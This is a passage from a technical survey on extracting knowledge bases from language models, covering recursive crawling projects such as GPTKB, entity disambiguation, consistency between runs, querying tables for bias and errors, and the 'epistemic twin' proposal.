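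Nguyen, Razniewski and Weikum (2024), in *Cultural Commonsense Knowledge for Intercultural Dialogues*, instead ranked assertions by how often they recurred. Their collection, Mango, contains statements about cultures, such as that tipping is not common practice in Japan. They gave GPT-3.5 either a concept or a culture and asked for the other, which avoids many of the senseless pairs that come from combining two lists. They ran each prompt five times, obtained 581,563 distinct assertions and kept 507,780 after simple rules removed vague cultures and overlong statements. A clustering program sorted these into 167,396 groups, and GPT-3.5 wrote a sentence to represent each. Using GPT-3.5 cost $112.

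Each entry in Mango keeps the original statements and their total frequency next to the new sentence, so a reader can check what GPT-3.5 first wrote. Frequency was a modest indicator of quality. On a scale from 0 to 2, judges gave the full collection 1.53 for cultural relevance and the 60,000 most frequent assertions 1.59. But frequency also depends on the list of inputs, since the inputs "tipping" and "leaving tip" both add to the same cluster.

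The prompts may also exaggerate differences between cultures. Every example contrasted two cultures, such as rice being a staple in East Asia and a side dish in Europe. A model given five such examples will probably generate another contrast, even for a concept that people treat much the same everywhere. Prompts without contrasts would show how many of the differences GPT-3.5 still generates.

### Extractions from newer models

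Some recent projects extract facts about named entities, such as *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which used GPT-4.1. For commonsense, a well-documented recent example is *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (Tonga, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for if-then statements about daily life in China, Egypt, England, Indonesia and Japan, covering 65 subtopics such as breakfast and weddings. GPT-4o then broke many of the statements into smaller steps and continued them over three rounds. The researchers did not train a critic, but they removed duplicates and malformed entries, which left 37,363 assertions in English and 16,709 in the countries' own languages.

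Two native speakers per country judged whether samples were correct and whether they were specific to the country.

| Country | Correct, in English | Correct, in local language | Specific, in English | Specific, in local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 86.9% | 85.2% | 80.8% | 59.1% |
| Egypt | 89.2% | 82.8% | 56.9% | 13.4% |
| Indonesia | 81.0% | 70.7% | 40.0% | 42.1% |
| Japan | 88.3% | 83.4% | 72.7% | 55.9% |

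For England, the judges found 96.6% of the assertions correct and 40.0% specific. Tonga and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o expresses cultural knowledge better in English. A prompt in Arabic may instead make Egypt the default, so that GPT-4o describes ordinary life there without stressing what is unusual about it. When Tonga and colleagues gave the assertions to smaller models as help with questions about Arab and Indonesian customs, assertions in the local language helped slightly more on average than those in English. Under either explanation, an English table is a poor guide to what GPT-4o would say to an Egyptian in Arabic.

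The program also changed some of GPT-4o's answers by replacing new actions with the wording of closely similar ones already in the collection. This keeps chains of actions connected, but a stored assertion may differ from what the model wrote, which is another reason to keep the raw output.

With current models, the size of a table depends heavily on settings such as reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through before it answers. *Beyond Questions* (2026) elicited triples about 500 subjects from a range of models. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 11.0 triples per subject at low reasoning effort, 18.6 at medium and 23.3 at high. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 44.8 and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro only 12.9, so a longer list is not a sign of a more capable model.

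Wording had a smaller effect in *Probing the Knowledge Boundary* (2026), which extracted technical knowledge. Replacing two phrases in the prompts with synonyms raised the number of statements by 6.3%. The study also reports raw, unique and valid statement counts for each model. On deep learning, DeepSeek-R1-7B produced 3,961 raw statements and Llama-3.1-8B produced 3,045. Removing duplicates and errors reduced these totals to 2,915 and 2,674. Readers need both the raw and filtered counts to see that most of DeepSeek's lead consisted of repeats and mistakes.

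## Letting the model choose the next subject

Querying a model about a fixed list of subjects reveals nothing about subjects outside the list. Recursive extraction needs only one starting entity. Researchers prompt the model for triples about that entity, then about the people, places and things in the answers, and so on. Tables made this way contain tens of millions of triples on topics that no researcher chose. But two runs of the same model can differ substantially, and the largest tables leave out almost all commonsense knowledge.

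### A queue of entities

The program works through a queue:

1. Put the start entity in the queue.
2. Take the first entity from the queue and ask the model for triples about it.
3. Have the model pick out the named entities among the objects. A named entity is a particular thing with its own name, such as a person, a city or a film.
4. Add each named entity that has not been in the queue before to the end of the queue.
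5. Go back to step 2, until the queue is empty or the money runs out.

If the start entity is Alan Turing, the model's triples might link him to Sherborne School and King's College, where he studied. Both join the queue, but his date of birth does not. Entities one step from the start form the first layer, the new entities they lead to form the second, and so on. If every entity led to four new ones, the tenth layer alone would contain about a million.

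### From two steps to ten

Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023) introduced this procedure with GPT-3 in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*. They asked GPT-3 for the relations that suit an entity and then, in a separate prompt, for the objects of each relation. To discourage guessing, they took questions that GPT-3 had answered wrongly and included them in the prompt as examples with the answer "Don't know". They also had GPT-3 reword the entity's name and each relation, and kept an object only if at least two wordings of the relation produced it.

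They tried this on 100 starting entities. After two steps, 82.0% of the triples from the full version were correct, compared with 43.4% from the simplest version. They stopped after two steps because of the cost and because one mistake can lead to more.

In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) built a table called GPTKB from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They replaced the separate prompts with a single request for all the facts the model knew about an entity, and told it to return an empty list if it did not know the subject. They started from the American engineer Vannevar Bush and continued for ten layers, asking the model about 5.8 million entities and getting triples for half of them. Despite the instruction, the model still guessed at times. The table contains fictional characters that GPT-4o-mini apparently invented by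 changing a number, such as Officer K.I.T.T. XV and Officer K.I.T.T. XVI.

The prompt also influenced how much the model wrote, because it included figures of 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. In the finished table, 860,000 entities have 10 triples, 66,000 have 50, and most others are close to one of these numbers. The length of an entry is therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge the model contains about a subject.

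Hu and colleagues ran the same procedure on GPT-4.1 for version 1.5. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes version 2.0, in which GPT-5.1 supplied the triples and the cheaper GPT-5-mini did much of the sorting. The last column below gives the share of 1,000 sampled triples that an automatic judge with web search results found to be true.

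| Version | Model | Triples | Entities | Running time | Cost | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | 27 hours | $3,500 | 31% |
| 1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | 18 days | $14,136 | 75.5% |
| 2.0 | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | 70 days | $6,992 | 92.8% |

The 31% figure makes the first version look worse than it is. The judge called only 7% of its triples false and another 61% plausible, meaning that the search results neither confirmed nor contradicted them. For version 1.5, the judge called 19.5% false, and a manual check of 100 triples found 14% false. The judging methods changed between versions, so the column shows a clear improvement but not its exact size.

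None of the three runs emptied its queue. Hu and colleagues stopped the first two after ten layers. Version 2.0 made about a million requests for triples, so roughly 600,000 of its 1.6 million entities probably appear only in other entities' triples.

### Two things called Munich

The first two versions of GPTKB identified an entity by its name alone. In (Mathieu Amalric, notableWork, Munich), the object is Steven Spielberg's 2005 film, but a program that matches entities by name links the actor to the Bavarian city. It also queries the model about "Munich" only once, so the film probably never gets an entry. The opposite error is treating several names for one thing as separate entities. The first GPTKB has separate entries for "River Elbe", "Elbe River", "Elbe" and other variants.

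Version 2.0 gives each entity an identification number, a name, a one-sentence description and a list of other names. When GPT-5.1 produces the triple about Amalric, the program looks up the five existing entities whose names are most similar to "Munich". It then prompts GPT-5-mini with the triple and their descriptions to decide whether any of them is the object. The existing Munich is the capital of Bavaria, which cannot be an actor's notable work, so GPT-5-mini should answer that none of them fits. GPT-5.1 then writes a description of the new Munich as a film. When the film reaches the front of the queue, the prompt includes this description so that the model writes about the film rather than the city.

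Before it creates the new entry, the program makes another comparison with entities that have exactly the same name and the most similar descriptions. This helps with very common names. The table has 309 different entities called "Faculty of Law", too many for the right one to appear reliably among five candidates chosen by name.

The same procedure merges synonyms. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) gives the example of (Emerald City, contrastsWith, The Big Apple). GPT-5-mini matched the object, "The Big Apple", to New York City, and the program added it to that entity's list of names. The United States has 128 names in the table.

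Processing many names at once makes duplicates harder to catch. If the program handles "Munich" and "Munich, Germany" at the same time and neither is in the table yet, it can't match them and creates two entries. Processing all the names one at a time would avoid this but take about a year. The program therefore groups similar names and processes only one at a time from each group. It exempts names that have already come up more than 50 times, because they are almost certainly in the table.

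The program reduced 2.3 million names to 1.6 million entities and kept apart 132,000 entities that share a name with another. This has a large effect on simple counts. The eurozone has 21 members, but a version that goes by names alone lists 365, while version 2.0 lists 30.

Hu and colleagues checked samples of 100 decisions by hand. The program was right in 98 of 100 cases when it merged mentions with the same name, 91 when it merged mentions with different names, and all 100 when it kept mentions with the same name apart. One of the errors merged two noblewomen called Eleonora Gonzaga who lived about a century apart. An inspector who finds a strange claim about an entity should therefore first check the list of names merged into that entity. The claim may be true of something else, and GPT-5-mini may have made the mistake rather than GPT-5.1.

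Merging names before querying the model can hide inconsistencies in its answers. In the first GPTKB, the duplicate entries for the Elbe worked as repeated questions. Three of them gave its length as 1,094 km and two as 1,091 km, which shows that GPT-4o-mini did not have one settled answer. Version 2.0 queries the model about each entity only once, so it can't reveal this kind of disagreement.

### How accurate is version 2.0?

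One of the researchers checked 200 triples from version 2.0 and found 94.5% true, 2.0% false, and the rest in between. A second researcher rated 100 of the same triples and found 90% true. The two agreed on 90 of those 100. The automatic judge's figure of 92.8% true falls between their two figures.

All of these figures may depend on the descriptions. Hu and colleagues report that the share of triples the judge found true fell from 92.8% to 80.0% when it was given no description of the subject. One reason is that a triple can be ambiguous without a description. For example, "Munich was directed by Steven Spielberg" looks false if "Munich" is read as the city. But GPT-5.1 wrote both the descriptions and the triples, so a description might also lead a judge to accept a doubtful claim that fits it.

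A change of judges may account for part of the fall. The longer paper on version 2.0 gives results from three judges that worked without descriptions. They rated 79.9%, 76.2% and 83.9% of the triples true, an average of 80.0%. They differed far more in the share they rated false, which was 19.9% for the judge that could not write its own search queries and less than 2% for the other two. Even so, the descriptions probably make a difference. When Hu and colleagues were choosing a model, they rated a sample of GPT-5.1's triples by hand without descriptions and found only 83.5% true.

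Accuracy also depends on the distance from the start entity, though perhaps less than Cohen and colleagues feared. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) used the same kind of recursion to have GPT-5-mini generate roughly a million encyclopedia articles, and an automatic judge compared claims from a sample of them with Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 94.0% of the claims one step from the start entity and 56.0% six steps away. The share it contradicted never rose above 2%, while the share the judge could neither confirm nor refute grew from 4% to 43%. The more distant articles may contain more invented claims, but Wikipedia has too little information on obscure subjects to settle the question.

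### When the queue runs empty

A run stops by itself when the queue is empty, meaning the model's output contains no further subjects to ask about. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) tested whether this ever happens by limiting the extraction to narrow topics, with an instruction added to GPTKB's prompts to return an empty list for anything outside the topic. With GPT-4.1-mini and English prompts, all ten runs on ancient Babylon stopped by themselves, as did ten on the sitcom The Big Bang Theory and ten on the DAX 40, a German stock index. A typical Babylon run took three hours and about 20 layers.

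They then tried other languages and other models on Babylon, and broke off any run that was still going after 96 hours.

| Model and prompts | Runs that stopped by themselves | Average number of entities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, English | 10 of 10 | 1,670 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, ten languages | 7 of 10 | 3,896 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 2 | 960 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 of 2 | 737 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 of 2 | 440,000 |
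| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 2 | 190,000 |
| Teuken 7B | 0 of 2 | 5,199 |

The runs that failed to stop were in Italian, German and French, where the model kept generating slight variations on existing entities. In Italian, for example, "government of Elam" led to "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". Llama 4 Scout drifted off topic to Iraq's central bank, which dates from 1947, and DeepSeek-R1 treated "section of Babylon" as a named entity. Teuken, a small European model, often broke the output format and repeatedly added the same syllable to a king's name, and each longer version counted as a new entity. A huge table can therefore mean that the model repeats itself or invents things.

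No run without a topic limit has finished. Giordano and Razniewski suggest that a topic should be complete about 20 layers after the run first reaches it. If so, the first two versions of GPTKB, which end at layer ten, are probably incomplete even on topics they reached immediately.

### How much two runs have in common

A run that empties its queue could still have missed a great deal. Giordano and Razniewski compared runs using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of different items in the two sets together:

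J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In their example, one run finds Hammurabi, Marduk Temple and Nebuchadnezzar, and another finds Hammurabi and Temple of Marduk. The runs share one of four distinct names, so J is 0.25. This treats the two names for the temple as unrelated. A second measure uses embeddings to judge whether each entity has a match with nearly the same meaning in the other run. Two of the three entities in the first run have a match, and both in the second do, so the average is (66.7% + 100%) / 2 = 83.3%.

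The next table shows both measures for the entities in pairs of Babylon runs. Temperature controls how randomly the program picks tokens. It was 0, the least random value, unless the table lists a different one.

| What changed between runs | Jaccard similarity | Close matches in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.33 | 58.3% |
| Start entity | 0.33 | 57.9% |
| Temperature of 1 | 0.32 | 57.2% |
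| Model (only those that stopped) | 0.27 | 49.7% |
| Language | 0.01 | 21.8% |
| Language, after translation into English | 0.06 | 28.1% |

Changing the start entity makes no more difference than running the same extraction again, but repeated runs are not very similar to each other. If two runs are the same size, a Jaccard similarity of one third means that half of the entities in each run also appear in the other under the same name.

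Giordano and Razniewski conclude that the extracted knowledge is consistent but variably expressed. In their own figures, however, wording seems to explain only a small part of the difference between runs. The overlap is about 50% when only exact matches count, and it rises only to 58.3% when close matches count too. In one comparison, 1,060 entities from the first run had no exact match in the second, and only 152 of those had a close match.

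They also looked at 20 of the missing entities by hand. Five were in the second run under another name, such as "Marduk" for "God Marduk", and in two cases the model had not classified the phrase as a named entity. The other 13 were missing because nothing in the second run led to them. GPT-4.1-mini surely has information about Yahweh, one of the 13, but in the second run it never produced the triples that had led to him in the first.

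Well-known entities are more stable. The Jaccard similarity was 0.51 for the quarter of entities with the most entries in Wikidata, a large public database, and 0.22 for entities not in Wikidata.

The weak agreement between languages is harder to interpret because automatic translation creates some mismatches and the runs differed in size, from 412 entities in Turkish to 11,759 in Italian. Even if the Italian run had contained every Turkish entity, their Jaccard similarity would have been only 0.035. GPT-4.1-mini may encode much the same knowledge in both languages, but a table extracted in one poorly predicts what the model would list in the other.

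Different models can diverge even more in the subjects they choose when they aren't restricted to a topic. Saeed and Razniewski started three models from the subject Vannevar Bush and compared the first 120,000 subjects from each. Only 7.3% of all the subjects appeared in all three sets. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the low overlap to real differences in knowledge, but the models may have been working through similar subjects in a different order. A subject missing from a model's first 120,000 could have come up later.

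### Combining runs

Keeping only the entities that appear in several runs makes the result more stable. Giordano and Razniewski divided nine Babylon runs into three groups of three and kept the entities common to all three runs in each group. The proportion of close matches between the three resulting sets was 75%, compared with 58.3% for single runs. The sets were also much smaller, with 564 to 689 entities instead of about 1,670.

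The runs differ even more in their triples. The ten English runs on Babylon produced 53,320 different triples, of which 61% appeared in only one run and 1,160 appeared in all ten. Giordano and Razniewski published the 12,738 triples that at least three runs had produced, and did not check whether any of the 53,320 were true. An inspector would do better to keep all of them and record how many runs produced each one, as a measure of reliability.

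A triple's absence from one run is very weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. GPT-4.1-mini gave seven triples about the Celestial Bull, a creature from Babylonian myth, in two of the ten runs and none in the other eight. Absence from all ten runs is stronger evidence, but they all used the same prompts, so a different procedure might still find the fact. In *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, for example, repeatedly asking Llama 3.1 405B for more facts about a technical field soon produced few new ones. Having it divide the field into a tree of subtopics and asking about each one yielded about 20 times as many valid statements.

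### Why everyday concepts are missing

GPTKB has no entries for rabbits, nurses or divorce because its prompts instruct the model to return an empty list if the subject is not a named entity. Such words can still appear as objects, for instance in a triple stating that a particular person is a nurse. Version 2.0 also has the model write a one-sentence description of each class of things, but not triples about the class. Its users can count the ways GPT-5.1 describes individual people, but they won't find a triple about nurses in general.

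Hu and colleagues introduced the restriction because, in their early attempts, the program also followed other phrases and soon ended up collecting translations and facts about words. Cohen and colleagues had no such restriction, and their starting entities included donkeys, whales and maples, but they stopped after two steps.

Recursion is harder for commonsense partly because people can always make new phrases out of old ones, whereas the number of real films and cities is finite. A program that follows ordinary phrases can go from "rabbit" to "wild rabbit" to "wild rabbit in winter" and never run out of subjects, much as the Italian runs did with the government of Elam.

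It is also unclear when two everyday phrases mean the same thing. A good description can distinguish the two Munichs because they are different things, but there may be no right answer about whether "take a nap" and "sleep for an hour" are one subject or two. A program loses distinctions if it merges such phrases freely, but its queue fills with near-duplicates if it keeps them separate.

General concepts also often fail to lead to new subjects. Saeed and Razniewski found that links such as "engineer" produce thin articles that link back to one another, and they filter these links out. Many commonsense objects make poor subjects too. In (take a nap, Causes, have energy), the object can't simply be looked up. The program would have to turn it into a question, such as what people do when they have energy, and the nap may no longer be relevant to that question.

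Setting limits in advance can keep the recursion under control. The program in *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) follows general concepts, but it accepts only a fixed number of relations per concept, stops at a fixed depth and records which concepts it has visited. With five relations per concept and a depth of three, it can reach at most 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 concepts. A run always ends, but only because of these limits, so its ending doesn't show whether the model had more to add.

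A tree of subtopics would probably suit everyday life better, because an inspector could start from broad areas such as illness or housework and let the model divide them up. Tonga and colleagues' extraction from GPT-4o came close to this. An inspector could also follow only phrases that appear in a fixed vocabulary, such as ConceptNet's list of subjects. This would keep the queue finite and remove many near-duplicates, but the model could choose only among subjects that people had already thought of.

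## Querying an extracted knowledge base for what the model assumes

A prompt gives the model's answer about one subject. Finding which location appears most often in the model's answers, or which animals are described there as eating their own kind, requires searching thousands of answers. Nguyen and Razniewski tried such questions on the tables they had generated with COMET-style models. The rows behind some of the results show that they aren't the discoveries about the model they appear to be.

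### Counts, joins and text searches

The simplest query counts how many subjects share an object. GPT2-XL trained on ConceptNet gave these answers most often for its 10,926 subjects:

| Relation | Most common objects, with the number of subjects |
|---|---|
| AtLocation | desk (3,210), cabinet (2,481), sock drawer (1,771) |
| CapableOf | branch out (963), branch off (747), taste good (556) |
| Causes | death (2,504), tears (1,290), happiness (1,254) |
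| HasA | more than one meaning (1,387), seeds (1,316), peel (1,170) |
| PartOf | New Testament (914), human experience (683), Alabama (667) |

The sock drawer is the third most common location in this table, although it ranks only 190th in ConceptNet. The model gave it as a location for 16% of all subjects. Someone who saw one such answer would not find it odd and would have no reason to ask the model about sock drawers.

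A join matches rows with other rows that have something in common. In SQL, a widely used database language, a query for animals that eat themselves could look like this:

```
SELECT g.subject, g.object
FROM generated AS g
JOIN conceptnet AS c ON c.subject = g.subject
WHERE g.relation = 'CapableOf'
  AND g.object = 'eat ' || g.subject
  AND c.relation = 'IsA'
  AND c.object = 'animal';
```

The first line lists the columns to display. The second selects the generated table and names it g. The third matches each generated row with the ConceptNet rows about the same subject, because the generated table has no IsA triples and so doesn't record which subjects are animals. The remaining lines keep a pair only if the generated row uses CapableOf, its object is "eat" followed by the subject's own name (the two bars join pieces of text), and ConceptNet lists the subject as an animal. For example,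 the row (chicken, CapableOf, eat chicken) would pass.

Nguyen and Razniewski's own list includes chickens, flies, grasshoppers, mice, penguins and worms. Small changes to the query would change the list. The version above misses "eat other chickens" and any animal that ConceptNet lists only as a bird or an insect.

Other joins link rows into chains. The most frequent subevents of subevents are breathing, swallowing, holding one's breath, thinking and smiling. The most common parts of locations include beaches, seeds and peel, probably because the table lists some fruits as locations. Chains are less reliable than single rows. In a sample from GPT2-XL trained on ConceptNet, 66.6% of assertions were typical, so if errors are independent, only about 44% of two-row chains in that table consist of two typical assertions.

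A text search finds a word wherever it occurs. Searching for "airplane" returns the expected (airplane, AtLocation, airport), but also (scrap paper, UsedFor, making paper airplane) and (traveling, HasSubevent, sleeping on airplane). This would help someone inspecting what the model assumes about nurses, because answers about hospitals or women may also mention nurses. An inspector can also sort by sequence score, which ranks (librarian, AtLocation, library) 140th out of almost a million, though the score partly reflects how predictable the wording is.

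The same query can also be run on tables from different models. Hu and colleagues show side by side what five models answered about 100 entities when given the same prompt. For the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever, a GPT model gave 40 triples and a Llama model gave 14, and both had his birth date wrong. Agreement between models is weak evidence of truth because they may have learned the same mistake from the same web pages.

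### What lies behind a surprising count

A high count can come from the original language model, the training triples or the search procedure. The sock drawer's low rank in ConceptNet makes it unlikely that GPT2-XL was repeating a common training answer. Beam search is a more likely cause, because its scores favour phrases with predictable endings, such as "sock drawer". "Branch out" and "branch off" may have high counts for the same reason, since they are also rare in the training triples. Randomly sampling answers from the model instead would test this. If sock drawers became rare, the original count would reflect the search more than the model.

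Reading the raw rows also helps. If the 1,771 subjects are mostly socks, gloves and watches, "sock drawer" is a sensible answer, but if they include bicycles and rabbits, it is probably a default that the model gives when it has nothing better. Defaults would also explain the answer "New Testament", because the program asked what every subject was part of.

Triples in which an animal eats its own kind need similar care. Chickens do sometimes eat one another, but the models also copy the subject into the object by mistake, as in (chicken, CapableOf, cook chicken). A query that looks for the subject's name inside the object will return these errors along with any real beliefs about cannibalism. Finding the same animals in triples about cooking their own kind suggests that the model is copying the subject.

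Reading the rows can explain a puzzling count. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, counted the dates in GPTKB v1.5, the table extracted from GPT-4.1. Two years in the 18th century stood out, 1753 with 2,934 triples and 1758 with 4,233. For each year, more than 80% of the triples record when someone described a plant or animal species. Carl Linnaeus published the founding works of modern botanical and zoological naming in those two years.

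Entities of the same kind can also be split between categories. In the same table, Hu and colleagues list "person" as the most common entity type, with 1,077,803 entities, and "human" as the second, with 138,646. A query for "person" alone would miss about 11% of the people in these two categories.

### Allowing for reporting bias

Even when a count reflects the language model, reporting bias may distort it, because people write about the unusual more than the obvious. In 2006, the United States had 83 plane crashes and more than 100,000 motorcycle crashes, but Gordon and Van Durme found that web text mentioned plane crashes over twice as often. "Won the race" was six times as common as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners. Red hair had almost two-thirds as many mentions as brown hair.

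In the table of common objects, death is the most frequent effect, with 23% of subjects causing it. Fatal outcomes are more newsworthy than harmless ones, so the web text used to train GPT2-XL probably overrepresents them. ConceptNet's volunteers may have favoured them too. Checking how often death occurs in the training triples would help show whether the pattern comes from them or from the web text.

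An extracted knowledge base may omit obvious properties. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that text mentions colour less often for objects with one typical colour than for objects that come in several. If a table gives colours for cars but not for bananas, the model may still associate bananas with yellow.

Facts about people have similar gaps. Gordon and Van Durme point out that writers rarely mention a Canadian's birthplace if it is Canada, but do mention it if it is Egypt. Someone who counted only the recorded birthplaces would overestimate the share of immigrants. The choice of subjects can mislead as well. Lenat's Cyc once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone it had information about from that period was famous.

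A count skewed by reporting bias can still reflect what the model assumes. A model trained on text full of plane crashes may overestimate how common they are, including when it gives travel advice. The bias explains where such an assumption comes from, but the inspector still has to find out whether the model relies on it. To judge the size of the distortion, the inspector can start by comparing the table's counts with official statistics for events that have them, such as crashes.

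### Harmful generalizations about groups

In *Lawyers are Dishonest?*, Mehrabi, Zhou and colleagues (2021) looked for prejudice and favouritism in ConceptNet and COMET. They compiled 329 words for groups of people defined by origin, gender, religion or profession, and collected more than 100,000 ConceptNet triples containing those words. They also ran COMET on every word and kept ten answers for each of 34 relations, which gave about 112,000 statements. One ConceptNet triple links lawyers to dishonesty, and COMET produced the prejudiced claim that Muslims cause terrorism.

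Two programs labelled each statement positive, negative or neutral. Mehrabi and colleagues hid the group's name so that the programs' own biases would not affect the labels. One program uses rules to measure sentiment, or emotional tone. The other is a version of BERT that measures regard, meaning how well or badly a statement reflects on the people it describes. A group's prejudice score is the percentage of negative statements:

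O⁻(t) = 100 × |Sₜ⁻| / |Sₜ|

Here Sₜ is the set of statements about group t, and Sₜ⁻ is the set of negative ones. COMET produced 340 statements per group, so a group with 85 negative statements would score 25. Religious groups averaged roughly 25 when statements were labeled by regard.

Overall, 4.5% of the ConceptNet triples had positive or negative sentiment and 3.4% had positive or negative regard. For COMET, the figures were 37.4% and 21.8%. The two sets of statements are hard to compare, so the gap may not mean that COMET greatly amplified the prejudice in its training data. COMET had to complete every relation for every group, including what policemen cause. It answered "death", which Mehrabi and colleagues list as an example of bias. But death was also an answer for almost a quarter of all subjects in the later table from GPT2-XL, so it may be another default. Running the same relations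 on subjects such as chairs and bakeries would provide a baseline. Terrorism is not among that table's three most common effects, so the claim about Muslims is harder to explain as a default.

The labels are also unreliable for individual triples. A statement that firefighters face danger, for instance, is negative in tone without being prejudiced. When the regard program marked a ConceptNet triple as prejudiced, human raters agreed only 34% of the time. They agreed with the sentiment program 53% of the time, but that program missed about three-quarters of the triples that the raters considered prejudiced. The scores are better for finding groups that deserve a closer look than for measuring how prejudiced a model is.

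Mehrabi and colleagues then deleted every ConceptNet triple that either program had labelled positive or negative, and trained COMET again. The share of answers with neutral sentiment rose only from 62.6% to 63.2%, and the share with neutral regard from 78.2% to 78.6%. Human raters saw a larger improvement, from 55.8% neutral to 60.5%, but the quality of the triples fell from 55.8% to 49.9%. If COMET had learned its generalizations mainly from the deleted triples, we would expect a bigger change, so GPT's pretraining probably supplied many of them. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the programs missed many prejudiced triples, which stayed in the training data.

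This audit could find prejudice only against groups on its list, which omits non-binary people, for example. With a stored table, an inspector could search more broadly by scoring all 10,926 subjects and reading the rows for the most negative ones.

### An audit of GPT-4.1's table

Ghosh and colleagues examined GPTKB v1.5 for bias, accuracy and consistency. Only 22% of the people in it have a recorded gender, and these records lean towards women. Among politicians with a recorded gender, there are 3.12 women for every man, but among actors only 0.03. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4.1 to counteract gender bias, and that this mainly affected English-speaking countries and certain professions.

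There are simpler explanations. The table may list most female performers as actresses, which would leave few women among the actors. GPT-4.1 may also mention a politician's gender mainly when the politician is a woman. The ratio would then reflect whose gender GPT-4.1 mentions, and the table could still contain more male politicians than female ones. Prompting the model for the gender of a random sample of politicians whose gender is missing from the table would help test this.

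The geographical skew is clearer. The United States has 32% of the table's 63,000 cities, followed by Japan with 5.0% and India with 3.2%. China has 2.7%. The English prompts may have contributed to this skew. The American start entity may have contributed too, because the run ended before its queue was empty.

The audit found no consistent political slant. Positive facts, such as awards, were almost equally common for Democratic and Republican politicians, at 0.359 and 0.361 per person. Negative facts, such as convictions, were slightly more common for Republicans, at 0.0056 per person compared with 0.0042 for Democrats. By a rough calculation, these rates amount to only about fifty negative facts per party, too few to interpret.

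A join can test a table's consistency without an outside source of truth. Marriage is symmetric, but only 16% of the spouse triples appear in both directions. Ghosh and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 for 100 of the missing counterparts. Of its responses, 9% named the right person, 13% gave no answer and the rest were wrong. They conclude that the model cannot judge whether a relation is symmetric. But the test seems to measure recall, since a model could treat marriage as mutual and still be unable to retrieve the name of an obscure person's spouse.

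About 75% of the sampled triples were true, whereas GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Ghosh and colleagues infer that such tests overstate the model's factual accuracy, but the two tasks are very different. MMLU is a multiple-choice test on topics its makers selected, while GPTKB consists of statements the model wrote itself, often about obscure subjects. The table is more useful for showing where the errors are. The judge labeled 27.3% of the triples about politics false, compared with 17.5% of those about locations.

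Ghosh and colleagues also read 50 triples that they could not verify as correct. In 32, the object was wrong but usually related to the right one, such as the wrong Ohio district for the politician William McKinley. Nine had a subject that was obscure, ambiguous or nonexistent. The other nine had an odd relation, probably because the program that merged similar relation names had made a mistake, so an inspector who didn't read the triples could wrongly blame GPT-4.1 for them.

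Anyone can run similar queries on version 2.0, which contains GPT-5.1's answers. Hu and colleagues provide a web page that accepts queries in SPARQL, a query language for triples. They also provide an AI agent that translates plain English questions into SPARQL and displays the result. Users can also see how the program reached each fact from the start entity and which names it merged.

Hu and colleagues report that one query on version 2.0 returns 70,000 men and 34,000 women, whereas version 1.5 had more women than men. The reversal may reflect a difference between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1, but the extraction program also changed. Its new treatment of names alone can change a count greatly, as it did for the eurozone's members. A fair comparison of the two models would require using the same program for both.

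### Epistemic twins and the need for a hypothesis

*Epistemic Twins* (2026), a position paper from the group behind GPTKB, makes a general case for such tables. Benchmarks test a model on tasks chosen beforehand, and mechanistic interpretability traces a model's outputs to specific weights. The paper argues that with either method, researchers can find only what they already know to look for. It proposes building a large, human-readable approximation of the model, called an epistemic twin, which would set out the model's factual knowledge or beliefs without requiring a hypothesis in advance.

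Some of the queries support this argument. Counting was enough to make sock drawers and the year 1758 stand out, without a theory about either. The contrast with interpretability is less sharp than the paper suggests, since some interpretability methods also catalogue a network's features before interpreting them.

But the choices made in an extraction also limit what can appear in it. The 13 relations behind the sock drawer count leave out IsA and anything about what people ought to do, so moral assumptions can appear only indirectly.

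GPTKB lets the model choose the relations, and version 2.0 has more than 200,000 of them, which partly answers this objection. But every fact still has to fit into three parts. A distance involves two places and a number, so GPT-5.1 produced triples such as (Chemnitz, distanceToDresden, 75km), which a search for a relation called "distance" would miss.

GPTKB covers only named entities, so it leaves out far more, including almost everything that GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 assume about nurses in general or about divorce. A reader who took either table for a complete record of the model's assumptions might conclude that the model has no such assumptions.

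The wording of the prompt also restricts what is extracted. GPTKB prompts the model for all the facts it knows, which probably discourages guesses, doubts and opinions. A prompt about what most people would expect could produce a very different table from the same model. Giordano and Razniewski compared repeated extractions but left prompt wording for future work, so its influence is still unclear.

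Extracting a knowledge base requires fewer hypotheses than writing a benchmark. A benchmark writer has to think of each question, while someone designing an extraction only has to decide what kinds of statement to collect. The extraction will still miss anything outside those kinds. A second extraction with different choices, such as everyday concepts instead of named entities, would show some of what the first one left out.

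## Checking extracted statements against the model's other answers

An extracted table might contain the false assertion (red cloth, Causes, angry bull). Cattle see red poorly, and a bull in the ring reacts mainly to the movement of the cape. The row is weak evidence that the model believes the assertion, because the prompt required it to name something that red cloth causes. The model may have completed a familiar saying or repeated a triple it was trained on. Asking the same model further questions can help distinguish these cases from a belief.

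### Five tests for one assertion

The example below is invented. It takes the assertion about bulls through five tests, ending with a task that never mentions the claim.

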